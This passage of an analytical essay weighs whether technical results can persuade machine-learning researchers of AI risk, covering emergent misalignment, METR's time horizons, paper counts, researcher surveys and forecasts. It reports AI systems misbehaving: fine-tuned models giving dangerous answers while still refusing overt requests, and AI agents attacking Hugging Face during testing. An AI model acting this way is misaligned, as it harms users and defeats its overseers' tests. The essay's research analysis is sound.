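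A model that is only playing a villain can still do real damage if it is running someone's computer. A sceptic could read the villain stories as this kind of role-play, which would weaken the claim that the model has goals of its own. Carrasco-Farré thinks the risk is low for ordinary users of standard models and higher for organisations that retrain models. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia points out that the researchers chose flawed training data on purpose, whereas developers try to avoid it.

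Betley told Quanta Magazine that the finding was "totally accidental", so it lends the safety argument less credibility than it would if the argument's advocates had predicted the effect. It still adds some credibility, because it fits an older suspicion that alignment training changes a model only superficially.

### METR's time horizon

The third result measures AI ability rather than showing a failure. METR's researchers wanted to express AI progress in a unit people understand, so they chose the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) credits Richard Ngo with proposing the idea in 2023, so it came from the same circle as the argument papers.

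They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took people between one second and 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of them, for a total of 2,529 hours, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

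where t is the time people took and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks. The same curve gives it a 20% chance on a five-hour task.

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Across 12 leading models, it doubled every 207 days, with an uncertainty range of 166 to 240 days. Requiring success 80% of the time made the horizons four to six times shorter but hardly changed the doubling time.

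Other researchers soon used the measure. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) finds the trend clear enough to suggest that METR is measuring something real, but notes that a computer could score every task, and AI learns especially well from tasks like that. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to predict human completion times from models' results, because METR's way of extending its measure to other benchmarks becomes fragile when tasks are varied and open-ended. Many forecasts of AI progress also rely on the measure.

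Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) make a more basic criticism of the curve, which assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their version predicted results better on tasks they had held back. They also found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, so a steady doubling of the horizon need not mean steady progress.

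Kwa and colleagues reported some weaknesses themselves. Models did worse on messy tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though they improved on these at a similar rate to other tasks. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software, and AI performed about as the contractors' times predicted. A model's horizon therefore depends heavily on which people it is compared with. As models began to finish tasks that take a person a day or more, the task set also ran short of tasks long enough to test them.

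Some sceptics dismiss the safety perspective because they believe powerful AI is far off, and the trend is relevant to that belief. But none of this shows that AI is dangerous. A company can advertise a long horizon as a selling point, and a sceptic can accept the trend and still think that people will remain in control.

### Access to a company's data

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, and METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's home page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments.

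Anthropic has repeatedly shown METR unpublished material, including unredacted versions of the reports covered in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and in another review the following March. METR has still criticized the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's case about the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a survey of how people used its model, which METR considered too small and badly framed to reveal much.

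In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to the company's internal data. Readers have to trust METR's reputation when it relies on material they can't see, much as they would with an argument, whereas Nguyen and Fithian could recalculate the time horizons themselves. METR's earlier work presumably helped it get access to the data, but so did its contacts, and a stranger with an equally good benchmark might not have been given access.

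### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported that the animals could hold simple conversations. One of them, Herbert Terrace, studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded in 1979 that Nim was mostly copying his teachers to get rewards. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, warn that research on AI "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, could reach similarly mistaken conclusions. In their view, both groups of researchers read human motives into behaviour, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

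They also suspect bias. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they write that most claims of rogue behaviour come from a small, close community that already expected very powerful AI soon, and they warn of "groupthink". This is a serious objection to the idea that a demonstration can convince people regardless of who made it. If believers choose the scenario, the questions and the scoring, readers still have to trust that they chose fairly.

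This criticism applies more to some of the three results than to others. Anyone can see who won a game of Go. METR's tasks have fixed scoring, though METR picked the tasks. The criticism applies most to emergent misalignment, because the rate was 20% or 5.9% depending on the questions, and researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers. The OpenAI team used a stricter judge than Betley's and also read samples themselves.

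One answer to the comparison is that an AI model is much easier to study than an ape. Researchers can copy it, rerun it thousands of times, change one part of its training and examine its internals. They did all of this with emergent misalignment, and some of them worked at a company with little to gain from alarming results. Bias can also work against warnings about AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. In 2025, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, a result that a group set on exaggerating AI's abilities would be unlikely to publish.

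Scheming is a narrower claim than misbehaviour, though, and harder to establish, and these answers support it less well. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents was real, and METR investigated it, but Christiano described the agents as trying to do well on a test. Such behaviour is dangerous, but it isn't evidence of a long-term secret plan.

Summerfield and colleagues want stronger evidence because they take the risk seriously. A small check supports their concern about standards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. If the pattern holds, emergent misalignment is unusual in that so many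 teams have repeated it.

### Warnings or bugs

Nobody seems to have measured what ML researchers believed about catastrophe before and after seeing these results. Individual reactions to the emergent misalignment study varied. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who did not work on the study, told Quanta Magazine that it was clear evidence of a huge problem nobody could yet solve, and that it worried him. Sara Hooker, who led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, found it illuminating and expected researchers to find the right way to align models.

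The people who build AI systems mostly responded with repairs. KataGo's developers changed its practice games, and OpenAI's researchers proposed using the toxic feature as an early warning. Engineers can do this without changing their minds about extinction, as with the endless rallies in Pong. These responses are still a gain for safety, but they reach only the third grade of acceptance, not the fourth.

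A failed repair should worry engineers more than the original fault, because it is evidence that they don't understand the cause. The Go result is therefore more troubling than its subject suggests, since three sensible defences failed in a game with fixed rules. The OpenAI team reversed emergent misalignment, which sounds much worse, with about 200 examples, but they knew which model to repair. Carrasco-Farré warns that a model with this fault may keep refusing openly harmful requests while giving dangerous answers to innocent ones, so a developer who tests only for refusals could release it without noticing the fault.

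## Conference records and surveys of researchers

A few researchers' reactions to one experiment are a poor guide to a whole field. Conference records and surveys cover thousands of people. The records show what researchers chose to work on and what reviewers accepted, which can differ from the beliefs researchers report in surveys. For example, a researcher can publish on safety for years without thinking that AI threatens human survival.

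### Counting safety papers

In 2026, researchers used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML had accepted since 2019 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: the safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers in the safety class.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
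|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share grew about 25-fold, and it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 alone.

The team also searched the safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a tie, as did 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the team could retrieve. The number of papers from the established safety circle therefore grew about 30-fold, while the number from everyone else grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. The search missed roughly a tenth of the ties, far too few to change this pattern.

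The count has other weaknesses. The language model was given no more than an abstract for each paper, and safety is hard to separate from reliability. Authors who once described their work as robustness may now call it safety because the word has become fashionable, much as many language researchers began to call their work "mechanistic". The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. It therefore shows how far the subject has entered the main conferences but is a poor measure of how much safety research exists.

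The largest topics were interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Only 34 papers dealt mainly with scheming and deception, and nine with control, which means keeping a model safe even if it is trying to cause harm. The team would have liked to score each paper's relevance to human extinction, but found that language models judged this badly and that even people could disagree.

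### Other definitions, other totals

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. As in the other count, it jumped between 2023 (1.5%) and 2024 (4.0%). The agreement between the counts is limited confirmation, because both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes. Silva also classified a sample with a model from another family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to ethics or safety at all, but only 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count.

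Most of the uncertainty comes from how safety is defined. Silva compared the results with an earlier study that used a broader definition, which included robustness and uncertainty measurement. Of 1,882 papers classified as safety research in the earlier study, only 27% were classified as safety in Silva's first screening.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in papers from the three main ML conferences and the leading language-processing ones. About 9% of papers concerned safety in 2022 and 12% in 2025. The keywords covered hate speech, misinformation and factual errors as well as dangerous misuse. On this definition, safety was already a large subject before ChatGPT, and its share then grew by a third. On the narrower definition in the table above, it grew sixfold over the same years. People can therefore cite figures for either the claim that the field has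 embraced safety or the claim that it always cared, depending on which definition they use.

Agent foundations, the theoretical work that MIRI pursued, stayed about the same size between 2020 and 2025 while the rest of safety research grew. Silva reports that its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the total rose from 34 papers to 1,282, so the number of agent foundations papers went from six to about eight. MIRI's theorems did not start a line of work that the main conferences took up.

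Silva, a critic of AI safety, faults the field for ignoring harm to Black communities, which none of 2,182 safety abstracts named. The paper also found little work on the topics most relevant to people worried about extinction. Control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Some interpretability researchers were surely thinking of catastrophe, so 1.3% underestimates the share of researchers who had it in mind, but it still suggests that little of the published work addresses the danger directly.

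### Why the rise came when it did

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, after the deadline for ICLR 2023 and about two months before the one for ICML. The jump in safety papers came at the 2024 conferences, the first full set for which everyone had time to start a project after seeing what the chatbot could do and how the public reacted.

In the same months, however, leading researchers signed the statement on extinction (May 2023), and companies began selling chatbots to very large numbers of people. Those chatbots had to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A company would therefore want alignment training, safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) even if none of its managers had ever worried about extinction, and these three topics make up 40% of the safety papers in the three-conference count.

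Charitable money also helped, though its direct contribution looks modest. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, about 5% of the total and more than ten times as many as any other charitable funder. Its indirect effect could be larger, since grants also pay for training newcomers. MATS, the mentoring programme, led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation.

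Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why some risks get more attention than others: legal requirements, companies' commercial interests, how easily people can recognise a harm, researchers' preference for problems that promise quick progress, and industry's influence on universities. They say the list rests heavily on their own perception, but it does fit researchers' preference for results that are easy to assess. For example, a doctoral student can attack an open model, report how often the attack works and have a paper within months.

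The effect of outsiders' technical work is hard to separate from all this. Interpretability and alignment training began largely as safety work, and they account for almost half of the papers in the count. The early results in those subjects probably made some difference. But a useful method attracts people who want to use it, and ChatGPT would have drawn researchers to alignment training regardless of how the method began.

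Silva's data count against ChatGPT as the whole explanation. AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, even though chatbots gave ethics researchers plenty of new material. Something more specific to safety must have helped, such as its funding, its usefulness to companies or the appeal of its methods. A study of citations could narrow this down. If the 804 papers from outside the safety circle mostly build on results from inside it, those results probably attracted researchers to the subject. The field may instead have reached the subject independently if those papers mostly build on companies' product research.

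### What researchers say they believe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. That was 15% of those invited, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk, and respondents were paid.

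*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 respondents who saw one version of a survey question gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that future AI advances would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. Another version produced a median of 10%. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

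These figures suggest that the field had not dismissed the danger. The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 as in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release and just before the number of safety papers surged. By this measure, the surge did not follow a rise in the typical researcher's estimate of the risk. Beliefs may have shifted since then, but as of October 2025, AI Impacts had not published its 2024 results.

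The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people. AI Impacts cites this in response to the concern that worried people were keener to take part. It is a good defence of the sample, but it makes the 5% weaker evidence of persuasion. Most of those respondents can't have weighed the safety argument, and they may have chosen a small number to mean that they thought the outcome unlikely but weren't sure. The choice of sample does matter when the topic is plain from the start. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard whose average estimate was 50.5% before the event began.

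Researchers' opinions about priorities have changed more clearly. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 NeurIPS and ICML authors for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from autumn 2019, and 524 responded. Of those asked, 68% said the field should prioritise AI safety more than it did at the time, compared with 49% in 2016.

Part of that increase may come from a change in the question. The 2019 survey described safety as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends, which almost any engineer would favour. Respondents also had fewer influential publications than those who didn't reply, and more of them worked in universities. About 31% of respondents said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but the survey included no similar question about building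 a superintelligence.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. AGI here means AI that does better scientific research than the best human scientists.

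| Statement, in brief | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always switch off a badly behaved AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
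| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field emphasises that 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. But 43% also thought that people overstate the risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

Many respondents did not know the safety argument well. The argument for catastrophe depends on "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, but 63% of respondents had at most heard of the term. People who knew such terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

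Field suggests from this that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, advocates mostly need people to read their arguments, and a technical result that attracts readers could help a lot. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to learn the vocabulary. The sample also included safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the survey, and their answers would produce a correlation between knowledge and worry even if reading had never changed anyone's mind. The correlation was also weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

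Newer surveys are larger or more recent, but not better. According to AI Impacts, which is comparing a rival's work with its own, a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 50% more respondents than its 2023 round but a response rate of only 4%. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 authors of AI papers. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives these results:

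- 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. (The poll defined AGI less demandingly than Field did.)
- 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible.
- 49% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.
- Almost 40% wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems.

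*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping that work. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and calling a risk "plausible" does not assign it a probability. Still, probably few researchers today think AGI is too distant to worry about for the reasons researchers gave Field. Fewer than 4% told Cybernews that it was impossible.

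### Liking a text and being persuaded by it

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study to find out which introductions to AI safety appeal to ML researchers. They randomly chose authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences, and 28 of them rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers liked Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* most, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by the ML researcher Sam Bowman, then pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. They tended not to like an essay by Ajeya Cotra, and liked one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith even less, although both were popular among safety advocates. They complained about philosophical approaches and speculation, and asked for empirical evidence and more material from AI researchers.

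Readers preferred authors with technical standing, which would support the outsider's strategy if standing was the reason. But those authors also wrote more technically, so the pilot can't show whether readers responded to the name or the style. One person who read the results proposed repeating the test with the names swapped, putting Cotra's essay under a prominent ML researcher's name. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but doubted that they would have the money, time or access to researchers to test it. Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, also did better than Schulman and Russell, with a talk about what ML researchers themselves thought of AI risk. That subject may have made up for Gates's lack of credentials, though participants also knew that Gates was running the survey.

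The more serious problem is that a text can earn high ratings by leaving out whatever its readers would reject. Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and, as one commenter observed, makes no explicit claim about human extinction. Another commenter pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. Several people wished the pilot had included a question about how much each piece changed the reader's mind.

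Mild texts may still be useful, because a researcher who enjoys one might keep thinking about the subject and be more open to the stronger argument a year later. Nobody followed up with the 28 researchers to check this.

Field did measure beliefs before and after reading. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt from Russell, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts significantly changed their beliefs.

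So an author with excellent credentials won readers' approval but did not measurably change their views. However, the experiment was too small to detect anything but a large shift, since only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, and few people revise their view of their own profession that quickly.

### What changed particular minds

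Hinton and Bengio are the best-known researchers to have changed their minds, and both mainly cite the progress of AI itself. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In September 2026 he said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He explained that people had never before made beings that might soon be smarter than themselves. Bengio said in a TED talk that researchers had expected such AI in decades or centuries, "but it might be just in a few years".

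Neither man credits a safety advocate's theorem or benchmark score in these statements. Others have made similar statements. In July 2026, more than 1,250 AI researchers and executives signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the means to slow AI development if necessary. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes a signatory from OpenAI who said AI had advanced within four years from understanding language to making breakthroughs in mathematics. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, said society might not be ready for the rate of AI progress.

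*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of a panel of AI experts, a quarter of whom gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in 2026, 14 years before that deadline. Anyone who made that forecast has good reason to be surprised and to rethink other beliefs about AI, without an outsider first having to earn their respect.

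Progress can't be the whole explanation, though, because powerful AI is not necessarily dangerous. Yann LeCun saw the same progress and put the risk of catastrophe below 1%. To be alarmed by fast progress, a person also needs a reason to think the result could be harmful, and safety advocates had been supplying such reasons for years. Krueger had voiced worries about AI since 2013 in the Montreal group that Bengio led, so Bengio had probably heard the argument long before he found it urgent. On this reading, the outsiders' writing did matter, but it had little effect until AI became more capable, and their technical credentials had little to do with its influence.

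AI systems have also begun to provide demonstrations that nobody designed. In one, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers testing them. OpenAI disclosed the attack in late July 2026, and other developers soon reported similar incidents. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, suggests that the next two months may be remembered as the time when fears of catastrophe entered public consciousness, after two years in which people with those fears seemed to be losing the argument. The article is about the public, though ML researchers also read this news.

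Sutskever is the most interesting exception, if Ngo is right about the effect of Cotra's talk on him. Her essay was among the least popular in the 2022 pilot, so an argument that most of a small sample disliked may have influenced him more than the more popular pieces did. But Sutskever had also watched OpenAI's models improve from inside the company, and he too may have been responding mostly to that progress.

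All of this testimony is subject to the usual flaws of memory. People may not know what changed their minds, and citing evidence is more dignified for a scientist than admitting that a colleague wore them down or that someone's reputation impressed them. Journalists also tend to interview famous people. A researcher who quietly took an unknown author more seriously after a good paper would not appear in the record.

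Researchers who change their minds don't always change their work. Ngo recalls that ML researchers who agreed with an idea from alignment usually found it hard to act on its implications, partly because doing so would have upset their identities and career plans. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. According to IBTimes Australia, he similarly wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

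## Time, odds and side effects of the route

If companies are racing to build more powerful AI, an outsider's result has to change minds before those companies finish. Citation records are a fairer guide to how long that takes than famous cases are.

### How long new work waits

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. The economists identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to find the 3,076 small subfields in which these researchers had been working, then compared those with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive.

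After a star's death, former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase grew and within five years offset the co-authors' decline. Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They were often good papers, and the number in the most cited 1% for their year rose by 38%.

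Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. The stars had not kept them out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a panel of the main American funder, and three had edited journals.

On this evidence, an outsider might have to wait decades for a field's leaders to leave. But the newcomers in this study were established medical researchers from other subfields, and most of their papers added to existing work without overturning it. The economists also warn against applying the result to sciences organised differently. Leaders can also change their minds before they leave, as Hinton and Bengio did about AI risk while they were among the most honoured people in machine learning.

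*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) followed 661,643 papers published in 2001 for 15 years to measure how long individual papers take to gain recognition. A paper counted as novel if its references paired journals that no paper had cited together since at least 1980, and it scored higher if the journals covered distant subjects. One highly novel paper, on how an epilepsy drug works, cited a journal on gene expression alongside one on clinical psychiatry.

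The most novel 1% of papers in each field had 57% higher odds than papers that made no new pairings of ending up among the most cited 1%, but also 15% higher odds of landing in the least cited tenth instead of the middle of the range. In the first two years they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited, and they had a clear advantage only from the fourth year.

The results within a paper's own field are worse for the outsider's strategy, because highly novel papers lagged there for seven years and never gained a clear advantage. Their success came from other fields, where they had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited. A safety advocate needs credit from ML researchers, so late recognition from biologists would not help much. The study also excluded new pairings that nobody reused within three years, so it probably understates how often novel work fails.

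Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, analysed 22 million papers from more than a century. To score how late a paper's recognition came, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication, c₀, to its citations in its best year. They then added up how far the paper had fallen below the line each year:

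B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), from publication to the best year

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. A paper whose yearly citations rise by two each year until they reach 20 scores 0. A paper with no citations for a decade and then 20 in its tenth year after publication scores 90, which puts it in the top 1%.

The highest-scoring papers received few citations for most of a century. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard way to simplify data, began to attract many citations in 2002. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen did so in 1994, so even Einstein's fame did not guarantee quick recognition. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

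Late recognition is more common than earlier researchers thought, but it is still unwise to plan on it. Ke and colleagues left nearly 13 million papers that nobody had cited by 2011 out of their analysis. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that a paper's chance of later recognition falls rapidly the longer it goes almost unnoticed. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that a paper with no citations after ten years would probably never get any.

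### Delays in the cases

The technical results described earlier mostly did better than this. The table gives the year of each result and the year of an event that showed others took it seriously, such as Parliament's award to Harrison, Google's purchase of DeepMind, MIRI's larger grant or the release of Kimi K2.

| Case | Result | Recognition | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks for images | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years |
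| Harrison's watch | 1761 | 1773 | 12 years |
| RLHF | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari program | 2013 | 2014 | About 1 year |
| Logical induction | 2016 | 2017 | About 1 year |
| Attack on KataGo | 2022 | 2023 | About 1 year |
| Muon | October 2024 | July 2025 | 9 months |
| Emergent misalignment | 2025 | 2025 | Under 1 year |

Every result in the table since 2013 was accepted within five years. ML researchers read preprints and can rerun an experiment within days, so they have less reason to wait than Harrison's judges did. But the table leaves out results that nobody took up, and it doesn't show when people accepted an author's views, which takes longer and is harder to date. If RLHF helped Christiano find an audience for his warning in Toronto, it did so nine years after the paper.

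### The odds of a single attempt

Most attempts will fail before delay matters. Suppose an outsider has a 10% chance of producing a result that ML researchers respect, a 50% chance that they credit the outsider for it, and a 30% chance that this credit wins a hearing that changes some of their views. The chance of getting through all three steps is:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5%

These numbers are invented, and the last one may be too high. In Field's experiment, an essay by Stuart Russell, who has far better credentials than most outsiders, did not measurably change views. The estimate also covers only whether views change. If only one success in five went on to change what researchers do, the figure would be 0.3%.

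A low chance per attempt can still add up if many people try. If each attempt is independent and has a 1.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.985ⁿ. That chance is 14% for ten attempts, and it passes 50% at 46 attempts and 90% at 153. A funder with a large programme might accept those odds, especially if the failures still produce useful research, but one person choosing a career probably shouldn't.

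But the attempts would not be independent, because they would all face the same field. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ML researchers are closed to the safety argument whoever makes it, and a 50% chance that they are receptive enough that the last step has a 60% chance of success. Each attempt still has a 1.5% chance on average, but 46 attempts now give only a 38% chance of success, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

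So it matters more which step people improve. The first step has the most room for improvement, and AI tools are already making impressive results easier to produce. But the tools also make such results weaker evidence of ability. If they raise the chance of the first step to 50% and cut the chance of the second to 10%, the overall chance is still 1.5%.

Choosing a different kind of result helps more. An experiment that confirms a prediction of the safety argument can persuade readers who neither know nor care who did it, so the second step is unnecessary. If the chance of a respected result stays at 10% and the chance that it changes views doubles to 60%, each attempt has a 6% chance of success, and 12 attempts give a better than 50% chance of at least one success. Such experiments may be harder to find than a faster optimiser, which would reduce the gain, but the chance of producing one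 would have to fall to 2.5% to eliminate it.

### Whether there is enough time

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that there is probably very little time. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

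Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, from which they inferred that AI itself had sped it up 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain some errors, but doubted these would change the conclusion.

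Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. He sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion by then above 50%. Others fall in between. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not (*Quickly, There's No Time*), and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

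These forecasts can move by years within months. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone who chooses a strategy to fit the latest forecast may have to change it before finishing the work.

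Suppose an attempt that starts now takes until the end of 2030: one year to produce the result, one for the field to take it up, and two for the result to help the argument. Someone who sees a 70% chance that this is early enough, which roughly fits Erdil's forecasts, should lower the 1.5% estimate to about 1%. Someone who sees a 10% chance should lower it to 0.15%. More time would also allow second and third attempts, and let people learn from the first.

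Short forecasts leave too little time for anyone starting now to join a field, earn its trust over many years and then dissent. Faster versions of the strategy are still possible. Muon and emergent misalignment both spread in less than a year, and a person who already has a striking experiment could publish it next month. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when events take longer. By both standards, a quick experiment is better than a career spent earning trust. A deliberate slowdown would make the slower routes more useful, but safety advocates would first have to achieve it by some other means.

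### Making AI more powerful

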